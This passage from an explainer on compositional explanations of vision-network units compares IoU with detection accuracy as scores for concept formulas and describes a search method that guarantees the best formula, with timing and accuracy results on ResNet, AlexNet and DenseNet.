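A longer description can fit a unit better. The best single concept for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. With three concepts, the label became "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" and the IoU rose to 0.12. The ten-concept formula added baseball, tennis and badminton, excluded football fields and railings, and scored 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, not just bullrings.

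Mu and Andreas then took 128 random units and judged whether the concepts in each unit's ten-concept formula had something in common.

| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, with related words | 50 | towers, or bathrooms |
| One visual pattern, with unrelated words | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
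| At least some unrelated things | 40 | |

The second row is easy to mistake for the last. Cradles, buses and fire escapes have vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label, so the formula lists objects that have them. A person has to look at the images to tell such a unit from a polysemantic one, which responds to unrelated things.

Formulas also affect the count of unique detectors, because units share longer formulas less often. With single concepts, each label in this layer was assigned to 2.61 units on average, and "pool table" was assigned to 15. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were assigned to only one unit. With ten concepts all of them were, so the number of distinct labels would equal the number of units.

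### Does a longer formula explain more?

An IoU of 0.099 is still low. If the unit's mask and the formula's mask were the same size, only about 18% of the pixels in the unit's mask would also be in the formula's. So even a formula of ten concepts leaves most of an average unit's strong activations unexplained.

Part of the rise in IoU also comes from the method itself. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, point out that researchers judge the result by IoU, the same score the search maximises. The beam search also keeps its best shorter formulas at each step, so allowing more concepts cannot lower the score.

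They suggest judging labels by detection accuracy instead, which is the share of images containing the concept in which the unit's mask touches it. This resembles recall but counts images rather than pixels. Using both measures, they compared formulas of three concepts with network dissection's single labels.

| Network | Units | Formula has higher IoU | Formula has higher detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
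| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43.2% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 42.8% |

For about half of the units, detection accuracy is higher for the single label than for the combination. But detection accuracy has its own bias, towards short labels. Suppose a unit responds to horses in 90 of 100 horse photographs and to sinks in 80 of 100 sink photographs, and no photograph shows both. Its detection accuracy is 0.90 for "horse", 0.80 for "sink" and 170/200, or 0.85, for "horse OR sink". "Horse" scores highest, although it leaves out nearly half of the unit's responses. Detection accuracy also ignores false alarms, so a unit that was active in every photograph could score 1 for "horse".

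Makinwa and colleagues offer some evidence that their measure, detection accuracy, is more useful than IoU. For each ResNet-18 unit, they measured the network's accuracy on images where the unit was active and its labelled concept was present. Across units, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with detection accuracy and 0.04 with IoU for single labels. For three-concept formulas, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.12.

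Choosing the formulas by detection accuracy worked badly. It gave 438 of the 512 units a single concept, and the correlations with the network's accuracy fell. Detection accuracy worked better as a rule for when to stop adding concepts, which left 245 units with one concept. For 179 of those units, the concept was a broader summary of the longer formula they would otherwise have had.

A more direct test is to use a formula to predict what the network will do. Mu and Andreas found that the unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same edit fooled several other networks. They also pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, and the ResNet-18's prediction changed to "clean room", because a unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds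 to igloos. This edit didn't change the other networks' predictions.

These edits support the formulas in a way that a higher IoU can't, because the researchers used the formulas to predict the changes before observing them. But the edits are selected examples, and a NeurIPS reviewer of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) complained that this part of the paper has no large-scale measurements.

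### Finding the best formula with certainty

Another NeurIPS reviewer worried that the search might miss better formulas. Beam search permanently drops every formula outside the beam. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues added a heuristic, in the work that also labels lower activation ranges, that makes the search faster but guarantees the best formula only within the beam.

The search misses formulas with AND most easily. If "A OR B" scores well, A or B must have a fairly high score of its own, since the joint score can't exceed the sum of their separate scores, so one of them is likely to be in the beam. "A AND B" can score well even when A and B both score badly, and the search never tries the pair if neither is among the best few concepts.

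La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to search all the formulas without scoring each one. The paper estimates that scoring them all would take about 400 million hours, which looks too high. Its own expression for the number of formulas gives about 15.4 billion for 1,198 concepts and a maximum length of three. At the assumed 0.005 seconds per formula, scoring them would take about 21,000 hours, or 2.4 years, per unit. The larger figure seems to come from multiplying 0.005 seconds by the number of elementary comparisons instead of the number of formulas. Even the smaller figure makes scoring every formula impractical for a whole layer.

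The new method uses a few stored counts to calculate the highest and lowest IoU a formula could have. It treats pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, because two concepts can overlap only on pixels with several labels.

| Pixels | dog | white | dog OR white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the unit, one label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Marked by the unit, several labels | 3 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
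| Not marked, one label | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Not marked, several labels | 2 | 3 | 3 to 5 |

The counts for pixels with one label add up. For the other pixels, the total depends on how much "dog" and "white" overlap. If the 3 marked dog pixels are all white, the formula covers 4 marked pixels. If the two labels overlap as little as possible, it covers 6, because only 6 of these pixels are marked.

The IoU of "dog OR white" is the number of marked pixels the formula covers, divided by the unit's 10 marked pixels plus the unmarked pixels the formula covers. The highest possible value is (1 + 6)/(10 + 3 + 3), or 0.44, and the lowest is (1 + 4)/(10 + 3 + 5), or 0.28. If the search already has a formula that is certain to score at least 0.45, it can discard "dog OR white" without comparing any masks.

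The full search applies this idea to whole families of formulas.

1. For each concept, calculate the highest and lowest IoU reachable by adding more concepts to it, up to the maximum length.
2. Discard every starting point whose highest value is below the best lowest value found so far.
3. Take the remaining candidate with the highest possible IoU. If its estimate is a rough one based on totals over all the images, replace it with a tighter one based on each image's counts.
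4. If the candidate is still the most promising, extend it with every concept and operator, or compute its exact IoU if it is a finished formula.
5. Discard candidates again whenever the best lowest value rises, and stop when none are left.

The estimates can be too high but never too low, so the search can't discard the best formula.

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the method on 50 units from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on scenes, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam size of five for the other methods. The table gives the average time per unit.

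| Search | ADE20K, 847 concepts that never overlap | Broden, 1,198 concepts that often overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed best | 91 s | 5,768 s |
| Plain beam search | 450 s | 5,929 s |
| Beam search with the 2023 heuristic | 38 s | 102 s |
| Beam search with the new estimates | 12 s | 123 s |

On Broden, the guaranteed search takes about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as plain beam search. It computes the exact IoU of only 47 formulas on average but makes about 100 million estimates. Searching a layer of 512 units one at a time would take 34 days, compared with less than 15 hours for beam search with the 2023 heuristic.

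The comparison with beam search covered three networks. The last two columns average only the units for which the two methods gave different formulas.

| Network | Units with a different formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, guaranteed best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Slides for a conference talk on *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* add a fourth network, EfficientViT, with 26%.

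Some of these formulas differ only in how they join the same concepts, and have the same IoU. Apart from those, beam search missed a higher-scoring formula for roughly 7% of the ResNet's units, 23% of the AlexNet's and 28% of the DenseNet's. The scores it missed were only slightly higher, so it remains a reasonable way to estimate how well formulas fit a layer. It is less reliable for naming a particular unit, because most of the differing formulas contained different concepts. Many of these used AND or AND NOT.

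Formulas with the same IoU can suggest different things about a unit. For one unit, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data can't support this. The guaranteed search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but doesn't suggest that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms.

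The guarantee covers only formulas that grow by one concept at a time and use each concept only once, which excludes "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)" at any length. The search also becomes much slower for units that score below 0.04, and La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using ordinary beam search for those. The best formula is still only the one with the highest IoU, so the objection from Makinwa and colleagues applies to it too. The guarantee also holds for only one set of labels, whether people or an open-vocabulary model drew the masks.

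### Reading a low score

If a unit's best IoU over all the concepts is 0.01, no single concept in Broden outlines its strongest activations well. No short list of concepts joined by OR does either, because it would take at least five to get an IoU above 0.04.

A unit that matches no single Broden concept well may still have a precise description that uses AND or AND NOT, since each concept in such a formula can score badly on its own. The unit may also respond to something Broden has no label for, such as vertical rails. Mu and Andreas warn against taking a missing explanation as proof that a network doesn't encode a concept.

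A low score for one unit is also little evidence about the rest of the layer. Even if every unit scores badly for "horse", a weighted combination of them may still detect horses well, as Fong and Vedaldi found for most concepts. A researcher has to test the units together to find out whether the layer represents horses at all.
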